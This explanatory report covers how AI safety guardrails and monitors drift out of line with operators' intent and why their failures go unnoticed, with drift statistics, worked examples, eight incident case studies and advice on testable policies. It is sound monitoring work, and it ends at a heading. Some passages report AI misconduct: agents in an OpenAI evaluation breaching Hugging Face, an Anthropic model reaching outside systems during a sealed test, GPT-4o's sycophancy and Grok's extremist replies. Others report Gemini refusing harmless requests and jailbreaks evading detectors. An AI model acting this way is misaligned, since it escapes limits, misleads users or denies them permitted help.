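# How to tell when a deployed AI safety policy no longer matches its intent

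## What it means for a guardrail to go stale

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually add guardrails, which inspect what users send or what the model produces and block or flag anything a policy forbids. Many guardrails are classifiers, in which a small model scores each item and the guardrail blocks those that reach a fixed threshold. Others are word lists, hand-written rules or a second language model that monitors the first. The operator, the company or team that runs the system, tests the guardrail, approves it and switches it on. It then screens live traffic, often for months or years.

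A guardrail is stale when it still runs as configured but its decisions match the operator's intent less well than they did at approval. Decisions that were once right can become wrong because users, attackers, software and laws change. Staleness differs from bad design because a stale classifier passed its tests before launch, while one that was poor from the start should have failed them. Operators have no settled method for telling when a guardrail has gone stale. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes an attendee at 2025 workshops run by the US standards agency NIST, who asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

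A similar pattern occurs in legislation. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Jacob Hacker (2004) used the name "drift" for changes in a policy's effect without significant changes in its structure. He studied American social policy since the 1970s. Most programmes kept their rules, but the risks that families faced grew and shifted, so the same rules covered a smaller share of those risks. Hacker added that much of this drift was deliberate, since opponents of a programme could shrink it by blocking updates.

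### Intent, written policy and guardrail

People may use "the policy" to mean any of three things. The intent is what the people responsible want allowed and stopped, including cases their written policy did not foresee. The written policy is the text that states the intent clause by clause, with a version and a date. The guardrail is the mechanism that applies the text to live traffic. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes nearly the same distinction for machine learning in general, between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does once deployed).

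A written policy stops matching its intent when a case arises that its drafters did not have in mind. Suppose a clause forbids "instructions for making explosives", and its drafters were thinking of a chatbot that answers questions. The model later gains the ability to place orders online, and a user asks it to buy the ingredients. The drafters would want to stop that, but the clause does not cover it. The clause can also be too broad, for instance if it forbids a chemistry teacher's lesson on why fertiliser explodes.

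A guardrail can differ from the written policy because its classifier learns from training examples, which may reflect somebody else's policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested this with three off-the-shelf safety classifiers. They left the classifiers unchanged but added a clause to a written policy, making it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had been trained only to detect harmful content. On one of the two datasets, these two caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had learned.

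A guardrail can match the written policy perfectly and still not match the intent, because the text and the guardrail may both be out of date. An audit against the written policy will then find no problem. A guardrail may also match the intent better than the text does, if the people who labelled the training examples used common sense where the text was clumsy. In that case, an engineer who changes the guardrail to fit the text more closely makes it worse.

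Operators track these gaps partly through adherence, the share of all the guardrail's decisions that a trusted labeller judges to agree with the current policy. The labeller may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that labels items by applying the written policy. Sandoval and Topcu caution that a rise in adherence means the guardrail's decisions match the labeller's more often, which is only indirect evidence that they match the policy better. It is even less direct evidence that they match the policy's intent.

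### Five causes of staleness

A guardrail can go stale because the traffic it handles changes. The 2024 version of *Content filtering*, a page of Microsoft's Azure documentation, lists eight languages on which Microsoft had trained and tested its main text filters, and warns that quality might vary in others. Polish is not on the list, so if an application that uses these filters becomes popular in Poland, part of its traffic falls outside the tested range even though the operator hasn't changed any settings.

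People adapt to the guardrail. Users who are blocked rephrase their requests, and wordings that get through spread. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) covers ten months of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The share of attacks caught by a baseline detector fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its misses therefore rose from 2 to 55 in every 1,000 attacks.

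A guardrail can go stale when the model or software beneath it changes. Some guardrails take their input from the internal states of the model they protect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of such a guardrail to block 1% of acceptable prompts, froze the guardrail, and then updated the model. In the worst case, the share of acceptable prompts it blocked rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Operators who rent a guardrail may not learn of an update. According to a reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, *Updates to content filtering*, Microsoft publishes no changelog for its Azure filter and can tune the classifiers without changing the version number customers see.

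A guardrail can break without causing requests to fail. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with the ordinary success code. The only trace is an error message inside the response, which the customer's application has to look for. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found a similar failure when using reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, as safety monitors. Under a tight limit on output length, the hidden text left no room for an answer, so the reply came back empty and the surrounding software recorded a default score. At a limit of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), three models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Calling such a guardrail stale stretches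 the word, since it has partly stopped working, but its operator has the same problem as with a stale one, because every request appears to succeed.

A guardrail can go stale when a new law, product or social norm changes what the operator intends it to block. For example, a company that launches a children's edition of its chatbot wants to block conversations that it allows with adults.

### Three kinds of drift

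The literature describes changes in traffic and in labels with probabilities. Write *x* for an item, such as a conversation, and *y* for its correct label, with *y* = 1 for a violation and *y* = 0 for an acceptable item. P(*x*) describes which items arrive and how often. P(*y*) gives the share of violations. P(*y* | *x*), read "the probability of *y* given *x*", describes which items count as violations. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift between two times *t* and *u* as any change in the joint distribution of items and labels:

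P<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*) ≠ P<sub>u</sub>(*x*, *y*), where P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*).

The product on the right means that every drift involves a change in what arrives, in what counts as a violation, or in both.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct label for a cat is still "cat", but the classifier wasn't trained on drawings. The Polish conversations are another example of covariate shift.

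A change in P(*y*) means that violations become more or less common. Webb and colleagues note that this cannot happen alone, because P(*y*) is the sum of P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) over all items, so one of those factors must change too. It still deserves separate treatment because violations can become more common while looking the same as before, in which case the guardrail catches the same fraction of them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this label shift and writes it as a change from P(*x* | *y*) · P(*y*) to P(*x* | *y*) · Q(*y*), where Q is the new share.

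Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which means the correct label for the same item changes. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, which alters who counts as compliant even though the taxpayers themselves haven't changed. Changes in language can have the same effect even when the law and the operator's intent stay the same. If drug dealers adopt a harmless emoji as a code, a message that used to be small talk becomes an offer to sell drugs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, because the change lies outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

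The names for types of shift vary more between papers than the notation does. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* uses "prior probability shift" to mean a change in P(*y*), whereas Webb and colleagues list it among the common names for a change in P(*y* | *x*).

A guardrail can also go stale without drift. After a software update or a hidden breakage, the same conversations may arrive with the same correct labels but receive different scores. Comparing this week's inputs with last month's won't reveal the change. Guardrails that inspect the model's replies are a partial exception, because a new model writes different replies, which also changes P(*x*).

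### Why the failure is silent

Ordinary software tends to crash, time out or log an error when it fails. When a guardrail makes a wrong decision, it still passes or blocks the item, and the log entry looks the same as for a correct decision. The mistake becomes visible only once somebody supplies the correct label, and live traffic does not come with correct labels. Leong observes that a classifier can decline from 95% to 80% accuracy without producing any error signal, and periodic offline evaluation may find the problem only after days or weeks. Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference labels among the main barriers to monitoring deployed AI of any kind.

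In some fields, people can find out later whether an AI system's predictions were right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a way to do this for systems that interpret medical scans. A language model extracts diagnoses from the radiologists' written reports, and the hospital compares them with the system's predictions. The extracted diagnoses contain errors, but guardrails lack even this imperfect check, because nobody writes reports on the conversations they let through.

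Users may complain when the guardrail blocks a harmless request, but a user whose forbidden request goes through has little reason to report it, and the conversation sits in the logs among ordinary passed traffic. The number of blocks is a poor guide to these misses because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harm that slips past the classifier leaves that number unchanged. This is strictly true only for a new kind of harm that the guardrail never caught. If the guardrail stops catching a kind it used to catch, the number of blocks falls, though often by too little for anyone to notice.

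The operator also cannot rely on the classifier's own confidence. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated small changes in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model) that a safety classifier used to make its decisions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless items, fell to between 50% and 55%, close to chance, while mean confidence stayed at 70% to 75%. Because the changes were artificial, the result shows that confidence can mislead in this way, but not how often it does in practice.

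### A running example

Suppose a guardrail processes 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 violate the policy and 99,900 are acceptable. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable conversations it blocks, is 1%. Its miss rate, the share of violating conversations it lets through, is 10%. Its recall, which is one minus the miss rate, is 90%. Lowering the blocking threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Now suppose recall falls to 60% while everything else stays the same.

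| Per day | At approval | After the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 90 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptable conversations blocked | 999 | 999 |
| All blocks | 1,089 | 1,059 |
| Adherence | 98.99% | 98.96% |

Misses have quadrupled, but the daily number of blocks has dropped by only 30, which is within ordinary daily variation. If each conversation has an independent 1.089% chance of a block, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(100,000 × 0.01089 × 0.98911), or about 33. Real traffic varies more than this because of weekends and news events. Adherence hardly changes either. It pools all decisions, and acceptable conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so it mostly reflects how the guardrail treats acceptable conversations.

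The example's numbers are invented but plausible. OpenAI roughly estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show indicators of suicide or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures count users per week, not policy violations, so they support the example's 0.1% only as an order of magnitude. A false-positive rate of 1% is on the high side for a large public service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic classifier refused 0.38% of production traffic in total, and that even this rate limited its usefulness. The 90% stands for recall on live traffic, which a test set of hard cases does not measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* states that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average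 production traffic.

Other changes would move the number of blocks far more. If the false-positive rate jumped to 15.12%, the worst case Shire and Kim measured, the guardrail would block about 15,200 conversations a day, and complaints would soon follow. If violations doubled to 200 a day and the guardrail worked as before, blocks would rise by 89, almost three times the drop that came with the real decline. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.03% would add 30 blocks a day and cancel that drop. Meanwhile, the guardrail lets through 30 more violations a day than it did at approval, or 900 over 30 days.

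## How past failures were noticed, and how late

Eight failures between 2021 and 2026 left enough of a public record to reconstruct what the operator intended, what went wrong, who noticed and when. Two of the best documented, both at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concern the quality of Claude's answers, not safety rules. They are useful here because the detection problem is the same. In each case, a system kept running and reported no errors while doing its job worse than its operator believed. Anthropic also explained in unusual detail why its checks missed the faults.

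### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Administrators can write data loss prevention rules that stop it from using anything with a given label, such as "Confidential". In January 2026, customers found that Copilot was summarising emails that these rules should have blocked in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, though other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" in its service notice, as quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

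Published accounts disagree about what happened on 21 January. According to Office365ITPros and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026), customers first reported the fault that day. Underhill (2026) writes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that it was "first identified" then. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, which draws on Microsoft's own log of alerts, reports that Microsoft opened the alert on 3 February and a week later marked the problem as ongoing since 21 January. That date could refer to either a faulty update or the first complaints.

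The date is probably when the fault was first reported. Two accounts say so outright, and none identifies an update released that day. CPO Magazine (2026) also concludes that the fault's start date is therefore unknown. Office365ITPros raises the possibility that the fault had always existed, in which case the filter was defective from the start and had not become outdated.

On this reading, 13 days passed between the first complaints and Microsoft's alert. Engineers identified the cause and started deploying a patch less than three hours after the alert was opened, so nearly all of the delay came before Microsoft formally treated the complaints as a fault. The wider public learned of the problem on 18 February from the news site BleepingComputer. The Stack suggests that the alert drew little attention because it described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and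 did not mention that a protection had failed.

None of these accounts mentions an internal monitor that caught the problem, although a simple test would have caught it. The Office365ITPros article describes one such test. Its writer sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot correctly withheld the contents, but by then the fix had reached his organisation. He writes about this software for a living and his own organisation was affected, yet he learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

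Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its data protection policies "remained intact". Both statements can be true even when a guardrail has failed. In this case the written policy was intact, but Copilot did not apply it to two folders.

### Two rounds of quality faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and intends all of them to give users the same quality. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that broke this consistency in August 2025. On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the model's total, to servers configured for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two faults in how the system chose each next token. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. The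 other was a deeper bug that an old workaround had been hiding, and it surfaced when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the problem behind it.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were hard to interpret because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server also tended to be sent back there, so some people had persistent trouble while others had none. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected the two.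 The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, and Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average. Even if every misrouted request had produced a useless answer, the share of good answers would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Similarly, if 0.8% of the conversations in the running example bypassed the guardrail, its 1,089 daily blocks would fall by about 9, well within the standard deviation of 33. If 16% bypassed it, blocks would fall by about 174, and an operator would almost certainly notice.

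That larger bypass would let through about 14 more violations a day, fewer than half as many as the decline in recall in the running example, but it would change the block count almost six times as much. The bypass is easier to see because it also removes wrongful blocks, which make up most of the total.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

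- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, engineers shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
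- On 16 April, a new instruction told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. It hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests had shown that medium reasoning did slightly worse, and the company accepted the loss in exchange for speed. The clearing bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing showed no regression from the length limit, but Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. The reviewer found the clearing bug when it used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to the relevant code, but not when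 it used Opus 4.6.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit commenter who observed that a person working with the tool sees quality drop and can correct course, whereas in an automated pipeline the drop goes unnoticed until several tasks later. A guardrail's misses are more like the pipeline case, because usually nobody is watching each decision.

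After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed even though some of the company's testers had sensed a problem. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published policy on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the failure to several changes that together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. One of these changes was to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings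 to the signals used in training.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's stored tests and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern, and it launched the model because of the good results. The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

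The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, after two days of monitoring early usage and user feedback, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on 28 April. It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Its tests had therefore missed a fault in the update and had also not kept up with how people used ChatGPT.

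After Facebook engineers noticed that the system for "demoting" posts was failing, they took about five months to fix it. Demoted posts stay up but are shown to fewer people. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, reports that engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021. Posts from repeat offenders, which the system should have suppressed, were getting up to 30% more views. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

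A software bug dating from 2019 caused a surge of misinformation in Facebook users' feeds, though it had no noticeable effect for about two years. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until engineers fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it had detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary rises in internal metrics. Engineers therefore had some warning, and Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* attributes the delay to their inability to find the root cause.

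The extent of the harm is disputed. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were at potential risk, but Meta said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. These statements could both be true, because several short surges may barely change a long-run average. Meta also said the bug did not affect posts that were bad enough to delete.

People can also see an alert and misjudge it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to agents that went on to breach the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring of agents in training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

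### Failures in public view

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posts many of its replies publicly. On 8 July 2025 it produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software that Grok depended on had restored obsolete instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, including to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people. In practice, Grok put agreement with extremist posts ahead of its other rules.

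xAI wrote that it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Its statement does not mention an automated alarm, and since the replies were public, its staff may have learned of them in the same way as everyone else. To find the cause, xAI removed instructions and compared the results until it had isolated the lines responsible.

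In February 2024 Google added a feature to the Gemini app that created pictures of people. Google wanted it to show a range of people when a request didn't specify whom to show, and to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real individuals. Three weeks later, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) described two faults. The tuning for variety made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also, over time, become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests.

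Only the growing caution fits the definition of staleness, because the exception was missing from the start. Users shared the inaccurate pictures widely that week, and Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Raghavan thanked users for their feedback but did not say when the caution grew or mention any internal measure of refusals. The case is only weak evidence that users' complaints expose excessive blocking, because the pictures drew attention separately from the refusals.

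### A biological-weapons filter that did not run

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes these details from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

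A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filter's blocking and logging on the contractor platforms, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. The filter's records for these platforms were empty, as they would also be if the filter worked and nobody tried to misuse the models. An operator can tell these cases apart only by checking that the filter is processing traffic. In February 2026, while blocking and logging were still off, Anthropic published a risk report that omitted the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

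After the discovery, Anthropic had one of its models read every message people sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which testers try to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that similar gaps had become more likely. The Next Web does not report who found this gap. Like the missing exception in Gemini, it was a defect from the start rather than a policy that became outdated, but it is the clearest example here of a safety guardrail that failed without any visible sign.

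### What the eight cases share

| Case | Fault began | First noticed | Fixed or stopped | Who noticed first | Internal signal, and why it did not lead to earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and confidential emails | Unknown, by 21 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 | Patch rollout from 3 February | Customers | None on record; complaints came 13 days before the alert |
| Claude infrastructure bugs (answer quality) | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | Early August | Mostly 2 to 16 September | Users | Evaluations missed the decline; complaints looked like normal variation |
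| Claude Code changes (answer quality) | 4 and 26 March, 16 April 2026 | Early March | 7, 10 and 20 April | Users | Tests showed a small loss from one change, which Anthropic accepted; they missed the other two |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Before launch | Rollback from 28 April | Expert testers | Good test results outweighed the testers' unease |
| Facebook demotion | 2019, with visible effects from October 2021 | October 2021 | 11 March 2022 | Engineers | Metrics moved, but engineers could not find the cause |
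| Grok's extremist replies | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | Unclear | None on record |
| Gemini images | February 2024 | By 22 February | Paused 22 February | Probably users | None on record |
| Anthropic's filter on contractor platforms | May 2025 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear | None; the setting that disabled the filter also disabled its logs |

Users or customers noticed first in three cases and probably in a fourth. The operator's staff noticed first in two, and it is unclear from the record who noticed first in the other two. Only Facebook's account clearly describes internal metrics, separate from user feedback, changing while the fault was live.

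All eight cases stemmed from the operator's own software, settings, instructions or training. None began with a new attack, a new law or a change in what words mean, although any of these can make a guardrail outdated. This is probably because bad updates are written up more often than guardrails that gradually stop suiting their users. A bad update is a distinct event with a date and an identifiable cause, and engineers can reverse it.

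Faults were noticed sooner partly when they affected more of the traffic. The Grok and GPT-4o updates changed a model's behaviour for large numbers of people at once, and their operators reacted within hours or days. The slower discoveries tended to involve a small part of the traffic, such as two email folders, 0.8% of one model's requests, sessions left idle for an hour, or the contractor platforms. Averages hide such faults, and a test catches them only if its designers included the affected part. Facebook is an exception, since its fault was widespread and engineers saw it early.

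The delay came mostly in detection in the Copilot case and in diagnosis in the Facebook case. Microsoft took 13 days after the first complaints to open an alert, then found the cause in less than three hours. Facebook's engineers saw the surge when it began but spent five months looking for the cause. In the running example, where the decline adds 30 missed violations a day, a 13-day delay at either stage would add 390 misses. An 11-month delay, the length of the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, would add about 10,000.

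### Why these cases cannot show how often monitoring works

Failures that outsiders discover are much more likely to become public, because outsiders can talk about them. If a monitor catches a fault within an hour and engineers repair it, the company has little reason to tell anyone, so the table doesn't show that internal monitoring usually fails.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as a failure of AI, a record must survive, and the database must pick it up. Biases at each stage multiply. Sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English speakers who complain loudly is the most likely to get through. A guardrail that misses more violations than it used to is unlikely to pass the first two stages, because the harm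 may surface elsewhere and nobody may trace it back to the guardrail.

Studies that use these databases acknowledge the problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, receives only a very small fraction of media-reported incidents, and that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, describes slow-building harms such as emotional dependency as under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

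The sample also depends on who is willing to disclose failures. Three of the eight cases come from Anthropic, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. When its August 2026 risk report appeared, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

A company's full internal records avoid some of these biases. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft logged between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors also raised more false alarms in generative AI services (11.0% against 3.8%), and responders who see many false alarms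 may stop taking alarms seriously.

These figures show how misleading a public sample could be. Suppose that incidents reported by people were ten times as likely to become public as those caught by monitors. This factor is invented, but nothing rules it out. People would then have found 86% of the published incidents, even though monitors had caught 62% of all incidents. Someone who saw only the published cases would conclude that monitoring rarely works.

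The Microsoft records still favor automated monitors, because most of the incidents were ordinary service failures. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% were performance problems and 35.7% were failed deployments, which monitors for conventional software are designed to catch. Only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model, the category closest to a stale guardrail, and users often had to identify and report those. Chen and colleagues suggest that people played a larger role in detection because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and because many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

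Internal records also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. In January 2026, an early version of one of Anthropic's models reached outside systems during a security test that should have had no internet access. The company discovered this only in August, when it searched the records of past tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Until then, a count of monitoring successes and failures would have left the incident out. To measure what share of faults its monitors catch, an operator has to introduce some faults on purpose, so that it knows how many there were to find.

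## Writing the intent down so that it can be checked

OpenAI had a written policy against flattery but no launch test that measured flattery. An operator can avoid that gap by stating its intent as a claim that measurement could disprove. "Our chatbot does not help people hurt themselves" is too loose because it leaves open which conversations count as help and how many failures the operator will tolerate. "The guardrail misses at most 15% of conversations that violate clause 4" can be tested, as long as people agree on what violates clause 4.

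The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers start by turning each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. For instance, a ban on using the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make.

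### Clauses and borderline examples

The operator first splits the policy into clauses that each cover one kind of conduct. A self-harm policy, for example, might have one clause that forbids encouraging self-harm and another that requires the chatbot to respond when a user seems to be in danger. The operator then labels every violating example with the clause it violates. Sandoval and Topcu found that two classifiers lagged on a new clause, which they could see only because they measured that clause separately.

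Each clause needs examples near its boundary, because people rarely disagree about the obvious ones. *MindGuard*, a post by Sword Health announcing its own safety classifiers, contrasts a user who mentions a past suicide attempt with one who expresses a current intention. It argues that general-purpose classifiers treat the two alike, and so either interrupt therapeutic conversations or miss real crises. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) gives an example in which a despairing passage is followed by a request to learn Python, and the model just starts teaching Python. That reply would violate the second clause above but not the first.

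Alongside each example, the operator stores the agreed label, the reason for it and the version of the policy in force.

### Agreement between labellers

If two people who know the policy cannot agree on an example, no measurement can show whether the guardrail got it right. At least two people should therefore label the examples independently. The share of examples on which they agree flatters them, because even random answers would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

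κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers judge 200 borderline examples. They agree that 80 are violations and 90 are acceptable, so they agree on 85% of the examples. They disagree on the other 30, and each calls 15 of those violations. Each has therefore labelled 95 of the 200 (47.5%) as violations, so chance agreement is 0.475² + 0.525², or about 0.501, and kappa is 0.70.

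Correcting for chance agreement matters more on ordinary traffic, where violations are rare. If two labellers each find 10 violations among 10,000 conversations, with 5 in common, they agree on 99.9% of the conversations, but kappa is 0.50.

A low kappa on one clause often means that its wording is unclear and needs rewriting. Dropping the disputed examples is easier but hides the problem. Zhang and Ren kept only items on which all five of their annotators agreed. This produced dependable labels but probably removed many borderline cases, so error rates on the remaining items are likely to be too low.

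Some apparent labelling mistakes come from gaps in a definition. Zhang and Ren criticise a public dataset for applying the self-harm label to a request for ways to encourage a wife who wants to weigh more than 600 pounds. But they define self-harm as any deliberate behaviour or intent that causes physical harm to oneself, which arguably includes extreme weight gain. The policy's owner has to decide such cases and record the decisions.

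### A floor for adherence, and separate limits for errors

If the guardrail in the running example stopped catching violations but still blocked 1% of acceptable conversations, adherence would fall only from 98.99% to 98.90%. If the operator switched the guardrail off, adherence would rise to 99.90%, because the 999 wrongful blocks would disappear, leaving only the 100 violations as errors.

An adherence floor needs separate limits on misses and over-blocking. Suppose the operator requires adherence of at least 98.5%, a miss rate of at most 15% and a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. If recall falls from 90% to 60%, adherence stays above the floor, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 40% and exceeds its limit.

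The adherence floor allows 1,500 errors a day, and misses can account for at most 100 of them, so in this example the floor mostly duplicates the limit on over-blocking. It is still useful because the operator can estimate adherence from a fairly small random sample, whereas measuring the miss rate requires finding enough rare violations. Limits can also differ between clauses, because missing a request for help with a weapon does more harm than missing an insult.

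Operators mostly have to choose these numbers themselves. Rao and colleagues list performance baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. Participants in their workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

### Why the reference must come from the operator's own traffic

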